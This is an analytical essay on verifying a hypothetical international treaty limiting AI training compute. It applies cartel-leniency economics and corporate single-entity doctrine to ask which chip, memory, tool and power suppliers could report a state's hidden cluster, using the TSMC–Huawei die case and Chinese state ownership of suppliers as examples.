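# State-run AI supply chains and treaty breaches that need no outside partner

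## Why self-reporting exposes joint breaches but not those of a single actor

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on a long industrial chain. Foundries, which are companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs, make AI processors using specialized machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers. Memory makers supply the chips that sit beside the processors. Data centers house the hardware, power companies supply the electricity, and AI laboratories write the software and train the models. The whole chain is the AI stack, and each stage, with the organizations that supply it, is one link. The links often have different owners in different countries. For example, an American AI chip may be made in a Taiwanese factory with a Dutch machine and carry Korean memory. But a state can also own or direct many of the links, and a secret violation of an AI agreement might then need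 nobody outside that state's control.

No treaty limiting advanced AI development is in force, but researchers have drafted some in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A verifier, either a state or an international body, would check compliance. A breach is any activity that such an agreement forbids.

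Suppose a state secretly builds a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, 6,250 times the limit in the draft. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and the cluster uses 40 percent of that capacity, a training run would take about seven hours to reach the banned size.

A verifier could look for the cluster from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including satellite images, power records, inspections and chip tracking. It also includes whistleblowers, because insiders can know things that outside measurements miss. An analyst can infer from a roof's heat that a building uses a lot of power, but an engineer who works inside knows what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues also count on whistleblowers, both to find hidden chips and to enforce a ban on certain research, which may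 be even harder to detect by satellite. Wasil and colleagues describe ways around each method. A state can reduce the risk of whistleblowers by using secrecy and keeping the organization small, and it can avoid customs records by making its chips at home. Making them at home also removes a foreign supplier who might have talked.

The whistleblowers in these proposals are mostly individuals. An organization can also defect, meaning that it tells an outside authority about a breach it took part in or knows about. Competition authorities have decades of experience getting organizations to do this.

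### How a leniency program works

A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors to raise prices or share out customers. Cartels are hard to prove because high prices alone are not evidence of an agreement, and the members hold the evidence. A leniency program spares or reduces punishment for the first member to come forward. The United States started one in 1978, but few companies used it until 1993, when the Department of Justice made immunity automatic for a company that confessed before an investigation began and limited it to one company per cartel. *25 Years of Leniency Programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2019) reports that 53 jurisdictions had adopted such programs by then.

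Because only the first member to confess goes free, each has to worry that another will confess sooner. If every member could confess at any time and go free, nobody would need to hurry.

In an example with invented figures, two firms run a cartel, and each expects to earn another $100 million from it if it continues. The fine is $150 million, and the authority has a 20 percent chance of uncovering the cartel without anyone's help. A firm that suddenly undercuts its partner can make a one-off gain of $30 million before the cartel collapses.

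| What the firm does | Payoff without leniency | Payoff with leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the cartel; partner also stays silent | 100 − (0.2 × 150) = 70 | 70 |
| Undercuts its partner but does not confess | 30 − (0.2 × 150) = 0 | 0 |
| Undercuts its partner and confesses first | 30 − 150 = −120 | 30 |
| Stays in the cartel; partner confesses first | −150 | −150 |

Without leniency, confession costs 120, so neither firm confesses and neither has reason to fear that the other will. With leniency, the first firm to confess gets a payoff of 30. Leniency also makes cheating on the partner more attractive, because a firm that cheats and confesses no longer has to worry about a later fine. Frisch (2016), in *The Effectiveness of the Dutch Leniency Program*, traces this point to earlier theoretical work on cartels.

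Silence is still worth 70 to a firm that trusts its partner completely, and 70 beats 30. So the offer of immunity is not enough by itself. What breaks the cartel is doubt. Let q be the chance, as the firm sees it, that its partner will confess first. Let G be the expected future earnings, F the fine, d the chance of detection without a confession, and C the gain from undercutting. The firm stays silent only if

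(1 − q)(G − dF) − qF > C.

The left side is the value of staying silent, and the right side is the payoff from reporting first. With the figures above, the condition becomes 70 − 220q > 30, which fails once q passes about 18 percent. A firm that sees a one-in-five chance of betrayal therefore does better to report. Its partner can make the same calculation, and knows that the firm is making it. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of arriving first and can expect to lose about 60, compared with the 150 it would lose if it stayed silent while its partner reported.

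A cartel can withstand much less doubt when the fine is larger. Doubling the fine to 300 lowers the breaking point from 18 percent to about 3 percent. If the fine stays at 150 and the authority has no chance of finding the cartel by itself, the breaking point is still only 28 percent. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues, high fines strongly deterred cartels when the first to report received immunity, even with no chance of outside detection. The researchers attributed the effect mainly to distrust between partners. Real penalties also go beyond the fine. *Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines* (Connor and Miller, 2018) found that US corporate fines add to prison terms for managers and private damages rather than replace them.

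Leniency can also backfire. If members who confess late also get large discounts, the expected penalty for joining a cartel falls. Members can also use the program to hold the cartel together, by threatening to report anyone who cheats on the agreed price. Both problems depend on how the program is designed, and a strict rule that only the first applicant benefits reduces the problem of lower expected penalties.

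The same logic should apply to other offenses that take several participants. FREE Policy Briefs, for example, has published a proposal to extend leniency to corruption. For an AI agreement, the "firms" would be the companies that sell chips, memory, machines or services to the hidden cluster. The "fine" would be whatever criminal penalties, sanctions or market exclusion a verifier's member states could impose on them. The first supplier to report would keep its access to those states' markets, while those that had stayed silent would lose it.

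### Why more parties mean more exposure

An independent party is an organization that takes part in the stack but is not under the command of the state committing the breach. Each one adds a chance of exposure. Suppose that each has the same probability p of reporting at some point while the breach lasts, and that their decisions are unrelated. The chance that one party stays silent is 1 − p. The chance that all n of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one reports is

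1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 20 percent, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance of exposure is 20 percent with one independent party, 49 percent with three, and 74 percent with six. A state planning a breach would therefore gain a lot by cutting its outside partners from six to one, and would gain again by replacing the last one. With no outside partners (n = 0), the formula gives zero for any p.

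The weak point is the assumption that the suppliers decide independently. Six suppliers may all keep quiet because they depend on the same ministry for licenses or the same state bank for credit. In the extreme case they act as one, and the chance of exposure is 20 percent however many there are. Counting company names can therefore overstate n. If the six are subsidiaries of two corporate groups, and each group decides as a unit, then n is two and the chance is 36 percent. Borrell and colleagues noticed something similar in Europe, where the cartels that authorities uncovered increasingly traced back to a smaller number of parent companies, which took part in many cartels through different subsidiaries.

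The formula could also understate the danger that six suppliers pose to the state. Under leniency, a supplier that knows there are five others has more reason to fear reporting too late, so p may rise with n. The formula is useful as a rough guide to the value of removing partners, but not as a forecast.

### What leniency did to real cartels

Researchers can study only the cartels that were discovered, so it is hard to say how many leniency prevented. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, partly addressed this problem by modeling how the number of discoveries should change over time. If leniency helps authorities detect cartels, discoveries should jump when the program starts. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall because there are fewer to find. Miller tested the model on every US cartel indictment and information report (a formal charge brought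 without a grand jury) over a 20-year span. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

Borrell and colleagues report that leniency applications set off 60 of the European Commission's 89 cartel investigations between 1998 and 2014, about two-thirds. They also examined how long cartels lasted, using 182 decisions by the Commission and Spain's competition authority. The EU introduced leniency in 1996 and Spain in 2008, so they could compare cartels before and after each program began. Cartels already running when leniency was introduced lasted longer than earlier ones. A sensible explanation is that the fragile cartels collapsed at once and never entered the record, leaving the sturdier ones to be found. Cartels that formed after leniency was introduced were shorter-lived than those that had ended before it.

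Not all the evidence points this way. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 price-fixing cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that the stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on whether cartels broke up. High real interest rates did have an effect, presumably because they make future profits worth less today, which shrinks G in the silence condition. This is a problem for anyone hoping to apply leniency to states, because a government that regards AI as a matter of national survival will not abandon the project when borrowing becomes expensive.

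Leniency applications have also declined. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that they fell by 58 percent in OECD jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021. Lapenta doubts that a drop in the number of cartels explains the decline, though it could account for some of it, and argues that leniency needs a credible threat of detection from other sources. If authorities shift their staff to cases brought by companies that confess, other companies have less to fear from staying silent.

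On balance, there is a good case that leniency exposes cartels and a weaker one that it prevents them. Exposure is more useful to a verifier than prevention. But every cartel in these studies had at least two members with separate interests and faced an authority that none of them controlled. A state acting alone would have no partner and would face no authority outside its control.

### When there is only one actor

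Courts have already decided when two organizations count as one under competition law. The leading American case is *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984). Copperweld, a steel company, had bought Regal, a tubing manufacturer, and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. When a former Regal executive set up a rival business, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the company that had agreed to supply the rival's tubing mill, and the supplier backed out. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired against the new business, but that the supplier had not joined the conspiracy. It set damages at about $2.5 million, which the court tripled to $7.5 million under antitrust law.

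That left a conspiracy whose only members were a parent company and its subsidiary. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the verdict by five votes to three. The majority reasoned that a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire, because a conspiracy joins decision-makers that previously pursued separate interests, and these two never had any. Chief Justice Warren Burger compared them to a team of horses with "a single driver".

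The lower courts had asked whether Regal had its own managers, offices, clients, records and bank accounts, and had found enough separation to treat it as a second party. The Supreme Court rejected this test because a parent can take full control whenever a subsidiary stops serving its interests. Regal itself had spent four years as an unincorporated division of its previous owner, and the record contained no sign that its operations changed in any important way when it became a legally separate company.

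The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Viho v Commission* (1996). Viho, a Dutch office-supplies wholesaler, complained that the pen maker Parker divided European markets among its wholly owned subsidiaries. The court treated Parker and the subsidiaries as one economic unit because the subsidiaries followed the parent's instructions and had no real freedom to act independently. The EU's ban on agreements between companies therefore did not apply.

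Both courts decided their cases on whether there was a second party that could make its own decisions. Leniency depends on the same fact, though neither court was considering who might confess. Regal could not have reported to the Department of Justice before Copperweld did, because Copperweld would have decided whether Regal reported at all.

A state that owns its foundry, data centers, power company and AI laboratory is in Copperweld's position. It can order each of them to take part and keep quiet, and it can replace managers who refuse. A single-actor breach is therefore one in which every organization needed while the breach is under way answers to the state committing it. In such a breach, n is zero even if there are dozens of these organizations with separate names, boards and accounts.

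The comparison with a company fails in one respect that helps the verifier, because an AI agreement can forbid the hidden cluster itself, whether one organization builds it or ten. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the relevant American law, punishes agreements between separate parties, so the ruling in *Copperweld* left what the majority called a "gap", in which one large firm can legally do alone some of what two smaller firms may not do together. An AI agreement can avoid this gap by making a single-actor breach just as illegal as a joint one, though it would still be harder to prove.

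The other difference is much larger, and it favors the state. If Regal's managers had gone to the authorities against the wishes of their owner, Copperweld, they would have met prosecutors and judges who were independent of the company. A state that breaches an AI agreement controls the police, the prosecutors and usually the courts on its own territory. The offender therefore holds the domestic power to punish the breach, or to forgive it in return for a confession. It has no reason to fine anyone for taking part, and it can treat a report to a foreign verifier as espionage.

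This changes the incentives even for a private company, as long as the state can punish it. If the government in the two-firm example can inflict a loss of 200 on any company that reports, confessing first yields 30 − 200 = −170. A silent firm loses at most 150, when its partner reports and the outside penalty falls on it. Staying silent is therefore better at every value of q, even when the partner is certain to report, so neither firm has a reason to race to confess.

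A foreign verifier could offer leniency in place of the domestic authority, but the offer is worth only as much as the penalty it waives. A supplier with customers, bank accounts and factories abroad could find immunity valuable because it has a lot to lose there. A state-owned foundry that sells only at home has little for a foreign court to seize, and even less if it is already under foreign sanctions. Its employees, however, can have reasons to talk even if their employer has none.

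Most real suppliers fit neither pattern exactly. The Supreme Court expressly limited its ruling to full ownership and left open what happens when a parent owns only part of a company. States hold minority stakes, give orders to companies in which they own no shares, and host foreign-owned factories. Whether such a company would be free to report depends on who can give its managers orders and what happens to them if they disobey, so a share register cannot settle the question.

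## How to tell whether a supplier or partner could report a breach

A supplier that is free to report a breach may still have nothing to report, because it doesn't know what its customer is building or because it made its last delivery years before the breach began. A supplier is useful to a verifier only if it passes all five questions below.

### The five questions

1. Knowledge: does the party know enough to recognize a breach? An engineering firm that connects tens of thousands of AI chips inside an undeclared building passes. A company that sells photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that foundries use to print circuits, fails. Its customer could use the same drum for phone chips or AI chips, and the seller would see no difference.

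2. Command: is the party outside the control of the state committing the breach? Samsung, the South Korean memory maker, passes if the state is China, because Beijing can stop buying from it but cannot dismiss its managers. A power company whose chairman the state appoints fails, even if private investors hold some of its shares.

3. Access: can the party reach the verifier safely? A foreign supplier passes if the people who know about the breach work at its head office abroad. A contractor fails if those people all live on a guarded site, where the state can read their messages and stop them from leaving.

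4. Outside power: does another authority have the power to punish or reward the party? Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, passes. In 2023 the US government imposed a $300 million penalty on it for shipping over $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US trade restrictions, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). A trader in Taiwan with no American business could fail. As The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) noted, Taiwan did not treat unauthorized exports of AI chips to China as a crime, so the trader would have had little to fear at home.

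5. Timing: is the party still involved while the breach happens? A company that replaces worn-out pumps in the hidden cluster's cooling system passes. A company that sold the state a warehouse full of memory chips before the breach began fails.

Most answers are matters of degree, and the weakest one limits the chance of a report. A supplier with a 5 percent chance of recognizing the breach has at most a 5 percent chance of reporting it, however large the reward. Simply counting foreign companies can therefore badly overstate the state's risk of exposure. If four of the six independent suppliers in the earlier example know nothing, the chance of exposure drops from 74 percent to 36 percent.

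### Current and past dependence

When the state depends on a supplier is a separate question, because a state can buy in advance. Current dependence means the state still needs an outside supplier during the breach. Past dependence means it relies on goods it bought earlier, whose supplier no longer sees how they are used.

Samsung's sales to China illustrate the difference between supplying a hidden cluster and knowing about it. Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent China a total of 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them that December. A hidden cluster built from this stockpile would depend completely on Samsung, but Samsung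 would know only that it had once made very large sales to Chinese customers.

A verifier can use old sales records to estimate how much foreign memory a state might have in storage, but not to determine whether the state put that memory in a declared data center or a hidden one. One purchase can also create both kinds of dependence. For example, a foundry that received a chipmaking machine five years ago still depends on the manufacturer if nobody else can repair it.

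If nobody else can make a supplier's goods, the supplier can stop a program by refusing to sell them. But it can report a breach only if it sees what the state does with the goods after the sale.

### Why ownership does not settle the matter

Knowing who owns a supplier isn't enough to answer any of the five questions. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that is the world's biggest contract chipmaker, has a factory in Nanjing, in mainland China. A share register would show the factory as foreign, but its employees live under Chinese law. Officials could order them to keep quiet without owning any shares, and the employees might have no safe way to contact a verifier. The United States also has leverage over the factory without owning any of it, because the plant relies on a yearly US license to receive items under American export control, according to TSMC's annual report for 2025. A list of shareholders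 wouldn't show what the engineers know about their customers' plans or when the last order shipped.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

TSMC also provides a real case for trying the test. It made AI chips that ended up with Huawei, which US law barred it from supplying, and then told the US government. The rules were US export controls rather than an AI treaty, and the US Department of Commerce, which enforces them, had the role of a verifier.

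TSMC once made Huawei's Ascend 910 AI processor openly. In 2020 the United States tightened its rules on chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September of that year. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, but their equipment includes US technology. This allows the United States to bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a license, according to Claims Journal.

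Huawei appears to have got around the ban through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment. Sophgo ordered a chip from TSMC that closely resembled the Ascend 910, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. TSMC made the chips as dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Huawei used one die in each Ascend 910B and two in each 910C, a more powerful chip. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the value of the wafers Huawei bought through Sophgo at about $500 million.

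Sophgo and Huawei both deny this. According to Taipei Times (2024), Sophgo gave TSMC a detailed report to show that it had no connection with Huawei. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect and had "never launched the 910B chip". These denials are hard to reconcile with the physical evidence, because Patel, Nishball and Xie report that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others obtained contained TSMC dies.

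Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million of the dies, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, puts the number at nearly 3 million. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes a figure from government officials of more than 2 million, which is a minimum and so consistent with the other two. With 2.9 million dies, Huawei could make about 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues think Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the dies, but the research group Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will have used up the stock by the end of 2026.

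### What TSMC reported, and when

TechInsights, an outside research company from Canada, took apart an Ascend 910B in 2024 and found a die made by TSMC. It told TSMC before publishing, which prompted TSMC to notify the Commerce Department around the second week of October, according to The Japan Times (2024). TSMC also informed the Taiwanese authorities and, around the same time, stopped shipping to Sophgo.

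Other accounts make the order of events less certain. Li, in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, wrote that TSMC came forward after receiving a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Huawei processor. Li, in *TSMC reports potential Huawei chip regulation breaches to US authorities*, counted two notifications. On October 19, days before any notification became public, Taipei Times (2024) relayed a press report that the department had opened an investigation into TSMC. If a suspicious order did alert TSMC, the company was more vigilant than the teardown story suggests. TSMC's own annual report, however, describes only one notification, in October 2024.

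By then TSMC had little to gain from silence, because TechInsights was about to publish and the Commerce Department would soon have learned about the die anyway. In the earlier two-firm example, this is like raising the chance of detection without a confession from 20 percent to nearly 100 percent. The value of staying silent then falls from 70 to about 100 − 150 = −50, so reporting, which is worth 30, becomes much better. TSMC's report is therefore weak evidence that a supplier would come forward when nobody else is about to expose the breach.

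TSMC's report also came late. The company stopped shipments at about the time it reported, so most of the dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo must already have left the factory. The US government could not recover them, but it tried to prevent a repeat. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop sending China any AI-capable chips made with 7-nanometer or more advanced technology. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei. It also introduced the Foundry Rule, which CSIS describes as a "white-list" system for advanced chip production, to keep Chinese AI firms from using shell companies.

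Reporting did not earn TSMC immunity either. Six months later, Claims Journal reported that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more, because the penalty can reach twice the value of the illegal transactions. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists no export-control case among its material legal proceedings and describes continuing cooperation with the authorities. Even so, the first cartel member to confess under the American program, unlike TSMC, would have known its penalty in advance. A supplier that followed TSMC's case could reasonably conclude that reporting is risky, so a verifier that wants suppliers to come forward would do better to promise immunity in writing.

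### Which questions TSMC passed

| Question | Before the teardown | After the teardown |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Probably failed: no clear sign that TSMC had linked the chip to Huawei | Passed |
| Command | Passed: Beijing could not dismiss its managers | Passed |
| Access | Passed: its head office could contact US officials | Passed |
| Outside power | Passed: Washington could fine it or restrict its equipment | Passed |
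| Timing | Passed: it was still making the dies | Mostly failed: it had already shipped most of them |

TSMC passed four questions while its report could still have prevented the harm, but it did not pass the knowledge question until most of the harm was done.

TSMC argues that a foundry has a limited view of who finally uses its products and may be unable to verify a chip's performance independently. Heim argues that the chip was designed for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China. Heim has the stronger case, because TSMC had manufactured the original Ascend 910, and comparing the two designs could have helped it recognize the new chip sooner. But TSMC also had a reason not to look too closely, because the customer was paying it hundreds of millions of dollars.

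An authority can weaken that motive by penalizing ignorance. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a new US rule under which chipmakers can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to judge how powerful a design is. An AI agreement could impose a similar duty on suppliers. That duty would work only on companies that the verifier's member states can punish, and a supplier that correctly identified an AI chip might still not know which building it was going to.

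The table also simplifies how outside powers could influence TSMC. The United States could reward the company as well as punish it, and had agreed to provide up to $6.6 billion in direct funding for its Arizona operations. China also has leverage, because a 2021 law lets Chinese companies sue a multinational for losses they suffer when it obeys foreign rules. A supplier with more business in China and less in America might have weighed the same threats differently.

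The teardown would be hard to repeat against a hidden cluster. TechInsights could study the 910B because it obtained one, but a state that moves chips straight from its own foundry to its own secret building never has to put one on the market. Patel and colleagues, who were also outsiders, found a later scheme in which they say two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with HBM attached to non-functional chips. The group disclosed the scheme privately in January 2025 and publicly later, and believes it has stopped. That discovery also depended on goods crossing a border between separate companies.

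### A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents

The test is easier to apply to a specific breach, such as the hidden cluster introduced earlier. In that example, a state joins an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, then secretly builds and runs 100,000 H100-equivalents on its own territory. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's rated processing power by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so a cluster of Huawei chips with this rating would probably do less useful work than 100,000 real H100s.

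Such a cluster would have been among the world's largest a few years ago, but it is modest by 2026 standards. In early 2025 the largest cluster, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, already had 200,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so the hidden cluster would use about a day and a half of its output. Huawei's estimated output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, so the cluster would use almost six weeks of it. China could divert that many chips, but doing so would be a real sacrifice.

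Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 gives an idea of the physical scale. Patel and colleagues describe a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, performing about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. If each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, the hidden cluster would need about 333 of these systems, with 128,000 chips in 5,300 racks. Each system also contains 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, so the whole cluster would need 2.3 million of them.

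Each 910C needs two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about a quarter of the chips fail during assembly. The cluster would therefore need roughly 340,000 dies, or 12 percent of the 2.9 million TSMC dies that Huawei obtained. If a state had been collecting those dies for a secret project, TSMC would have had to notice before delivering the first 12 percent to prevent it.

The hidden cluster would touch every link in the AI stack, and each supplier would see a different part of it.

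| Link | What the cluster would need | What the supplier could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools and materials | Machines, spare parts and chemicals for the foundry | How busy the foundry is, but often not what it is making |
| Chips | About 128,000 processors like the 910C | The design and the quantity, but perhaps not the destination |
| Memory | About 1 million HBM stacks | The size of the order |
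| Data center | A building, cooling, racks and network equipment | The location and the number of chips |
| Electricity | A large and steady supply | The location and the load, but not its purpose |
| Software | Programs to run the chips and connect them | The scale of the system, if the operators ask for help |
| AI laboratory | Researchers and engineers to train the models | Almost everything |

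People at the laboratory and the data center would know the most about a breach, and a state can staff both with its own people. China's remaining foreign suppliers are mostly at the other end of the supply chain, selling machines, materials and memory. These companies may see a large order without learning that the cluster exists.

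## Which Chinese chipmakers, data centers and power companies answer to the state

A Chinese company that knew all about a hidden cluster might never report it, because the state could order it to keep quiet. For the parts of the supply chain inside China, the most important question is therefore whether the state can command the companies involved. The ownership evidence is mixed. Huawei, the most important company in the chain, has no declared state shareholder, while several of its suppliers belong to competing city governments.

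### The chipmakers and their owners

Huawei, formally a private company, designs the Ascend AI chips and builds them into complete systems. A trade-union committee holds about 99 percent of its shares on behalf of employees, and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds the rest. Employees receive part of the profits but have to sell their stakes back when they leave. Critics point out that Chinese unions belong to a national federation that the Communist Party leads. Huawei answers that the committee only holds the shares, and that employees elect the representatives who choose the board. If the critics are right, the Party could in theory control Huawei through its union. There is little public evidence that it has tried, and it has easier ways to control the company.

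State bodies hold the largest known stakes in SMIC, China's biggest foundry, which makes processors to Huawei's designs, although the company tells investors that no single shareholder controls it. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) describes how one of these state shareholders, the national chip investment fund or "Big Fund", increased its stake in June 2026. In a 2025 report, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the fund's three rounds of investment at about $100 billion. It also cited an estimate of another $73 billion in direct state funding for the industry between 2014 and 2021.

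CXMT is China's leading maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and is trying to mass-produce HBM. The city of Hefei provided much of its early funding, and the Big Fund invested later. CXMT planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, about $4.2 billion, by selling shares in Shanghai, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). Private shareholders at either company add little to the chance that a breach would be exposed, because they would see revenue and profit but not where the chips went.

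The House committee also found that state-owned enterprises supplied 69 percent of the revenue that five leading foreign toolmakers earned in China in 2024, and it concluded that most of China's chip industry is openly state-owned. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it measures who bought foreign machines in one year, when Chinese factories were stockpiling them. It is also of little use for judging Huawei, whose chips come from factories with other owners.

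### The toolmakers

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers, and China has found them harder to replace than any other chipmaking equipment. The most advanced type used in production there is the immersion DUV machine, which shines deep-ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is China's longest-standing contender in lithography. Its shareholders include Shanghai Electric Group, a city-owned company, and several investment funds (TMTPost, 2025). SMEE was due to finish its first immersion machine for 28-nanometer chips, which are several generations behind AI processors, in late 2022, but it missed that target by about three years, according to American Affairs.

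The government seems to have responded by dividing SMEE's work. TrendForce's *China's Lithography Push* (2026) relayed a report that SMEE had transferred its machines for printing circuits to another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng, and its packaging equipment to a spin-off, AMIES. In July 2026 a little-known company, Aishengna, delivered its first five immersion machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Potkin (2026), reporting for Reuters, found that Aishengna had 7 billion yuan in registered capital and only two shareholders, both state-owned. One source told Potkin that the company had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

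However, SMEE was still promoting machines for printing circuits in November 2026 and claimed that more than 90 percent of their key components came from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). It may have kept the older "dry" machines, which work without the water layer, as American Affairs had expected. Which company has the engineers hardly matters for the independence test, because city governments back all of the companies.

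SiCarrier, which makes several other kinds of chipmaking equipment, belongs to the city of Shenzhen. The House Select Committee on the CCP traced its ownership to a subsidiary of the agency that manages the city's companies. The same subsidiary owns the memory maker SwaySure and two chip manufacturers, PXW and PST. SiCarrier also has subsidiaries for photoresist and precision optics, and one person, Yu Hai, appears as an officer of each. The committee counts Yuliangsheng as another SiCarrier subsidiary, but American Affairs describes it as a joint venture that SiCarrier half owns.

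| Company | What it would provide | Main owners | How the state could enforce an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Chip designs and complete systems | Employees, through a union committee | Law, and control of the factories that supply it |
| SMIC | Processors | State bodies and public investors | Shareholding, funding and political pressure |
| CXMT | Memory | Local state funds, the Big Fund and private investors | Shareholding and funding |
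| SMEE | Lithography machines | Shanghai state companies and investment funds | Shareholding and reorganization |
| SiCarrier | Other chipmaking machines | City of Shenzhen | Direct ownership |
| Yuliangsheng | Immersion lithography machines | SiCarrier and a Shanghai partner | Ownership through SiCarrier |

None of the six passes the command test. Huawei comes closest, but it also has more to lose abroad than the others. It had over 30 percent of the world telecom equipment market in 2023, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*. However, its growth markets are in regions such as the Middle East and Southeast Asia, where American influence is weaker. It has also survived years of US sanctions, so the threat of more would have less effect.

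### Huawei as coordinator

Huawei's influence reaches well beyond the companies in which it holds shares. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei was investing in suppliers of lithography equipment and helping them get their machines into factories, including SMIC's (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, described Huawei's part as "a project management role". Lin argued that a prototype is useless by itself because thousands of vendors and customers have to coordinate. Li (2026), in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, also described Huawei as a central organizer.

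Nikkei Asia reported that Huawei's chip-design unit, HiSilicon, sent a team to one supplier, SJ Semiconductor, to improve its packaging, the step that joins processors and memory. Other Huawei teams worked with two more suppliers, SwaySure and the Qingdao chipmaker SiEn, attending technical meetings and helping solve production problems. Huawei had also hired hundreds of engineers with experience at companies such as TSMC and Intel.

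Huawei has its own engineers in many more factories than an ordinary customer would. In a hidden project, a few trusted Huawei employees could therefore coordinate several suppliers without telling any of them the whole plan. Those few employees would understand far more than anyone at a single factory.

The size of Huawei's network is uncertain. The figure of 2,000 companies comes from an unofficial summary of remarks that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, supposedly made at a meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025. The official accounts omit the figure, according to *American Affairs*. Huawei is also alleged to run 11 chip factories behind state-owned fronts. The company denies this, and *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) cites only second-hand reports to support the allegation.

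Huawei also denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. That could be narrowly true, because Shenzhen owns SiCarrier. But industry observers told American Affairs that HiSilicon had designed one of SiCarrier's software tools. SiCarrier tests its machines at PXW, which American Affairs treats as a Huawei factory, and both SiCarrier and PXW have drawn on former Huawei engineers. These ties make it hard to believe that Huawei and SiCarrier operate separately. Even if they did, that wouldn't help a verifier, because SiCarrier would still answer to Shenzhen.

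### What the law requires

Chinese law gives the state power over companies in which it owns no shares. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work and to protect any secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help.

Article 7 covers intelligence work, so some Western officials go too far when they treat it as proof that every Chinese company must obey any government order. Making memory chips for an AI laboratory, for example, doesn't clearly count as intelligence work. But if an intelligence agency ran the laboratory and insisted that chipmaking did count, a company would have no independent court in which to object.

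Laws that restrict disclosure are more useful to a state hiding a treaty breach. Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to "foreign judicial or law enforcement" bodies. A treaty verifier might not be such a body, but the Counter-Espionage Law, which China broadened in 2023, also covers documents and data related to national security, and officials can classify scientific and technical work as a state secret. A supplier that reported a breach could therefore commit a crime in China even though the cluster violated a treaty. An AI agreement could require its members to exempt such reports, but the company would still have to trust the government to honor the exemption.

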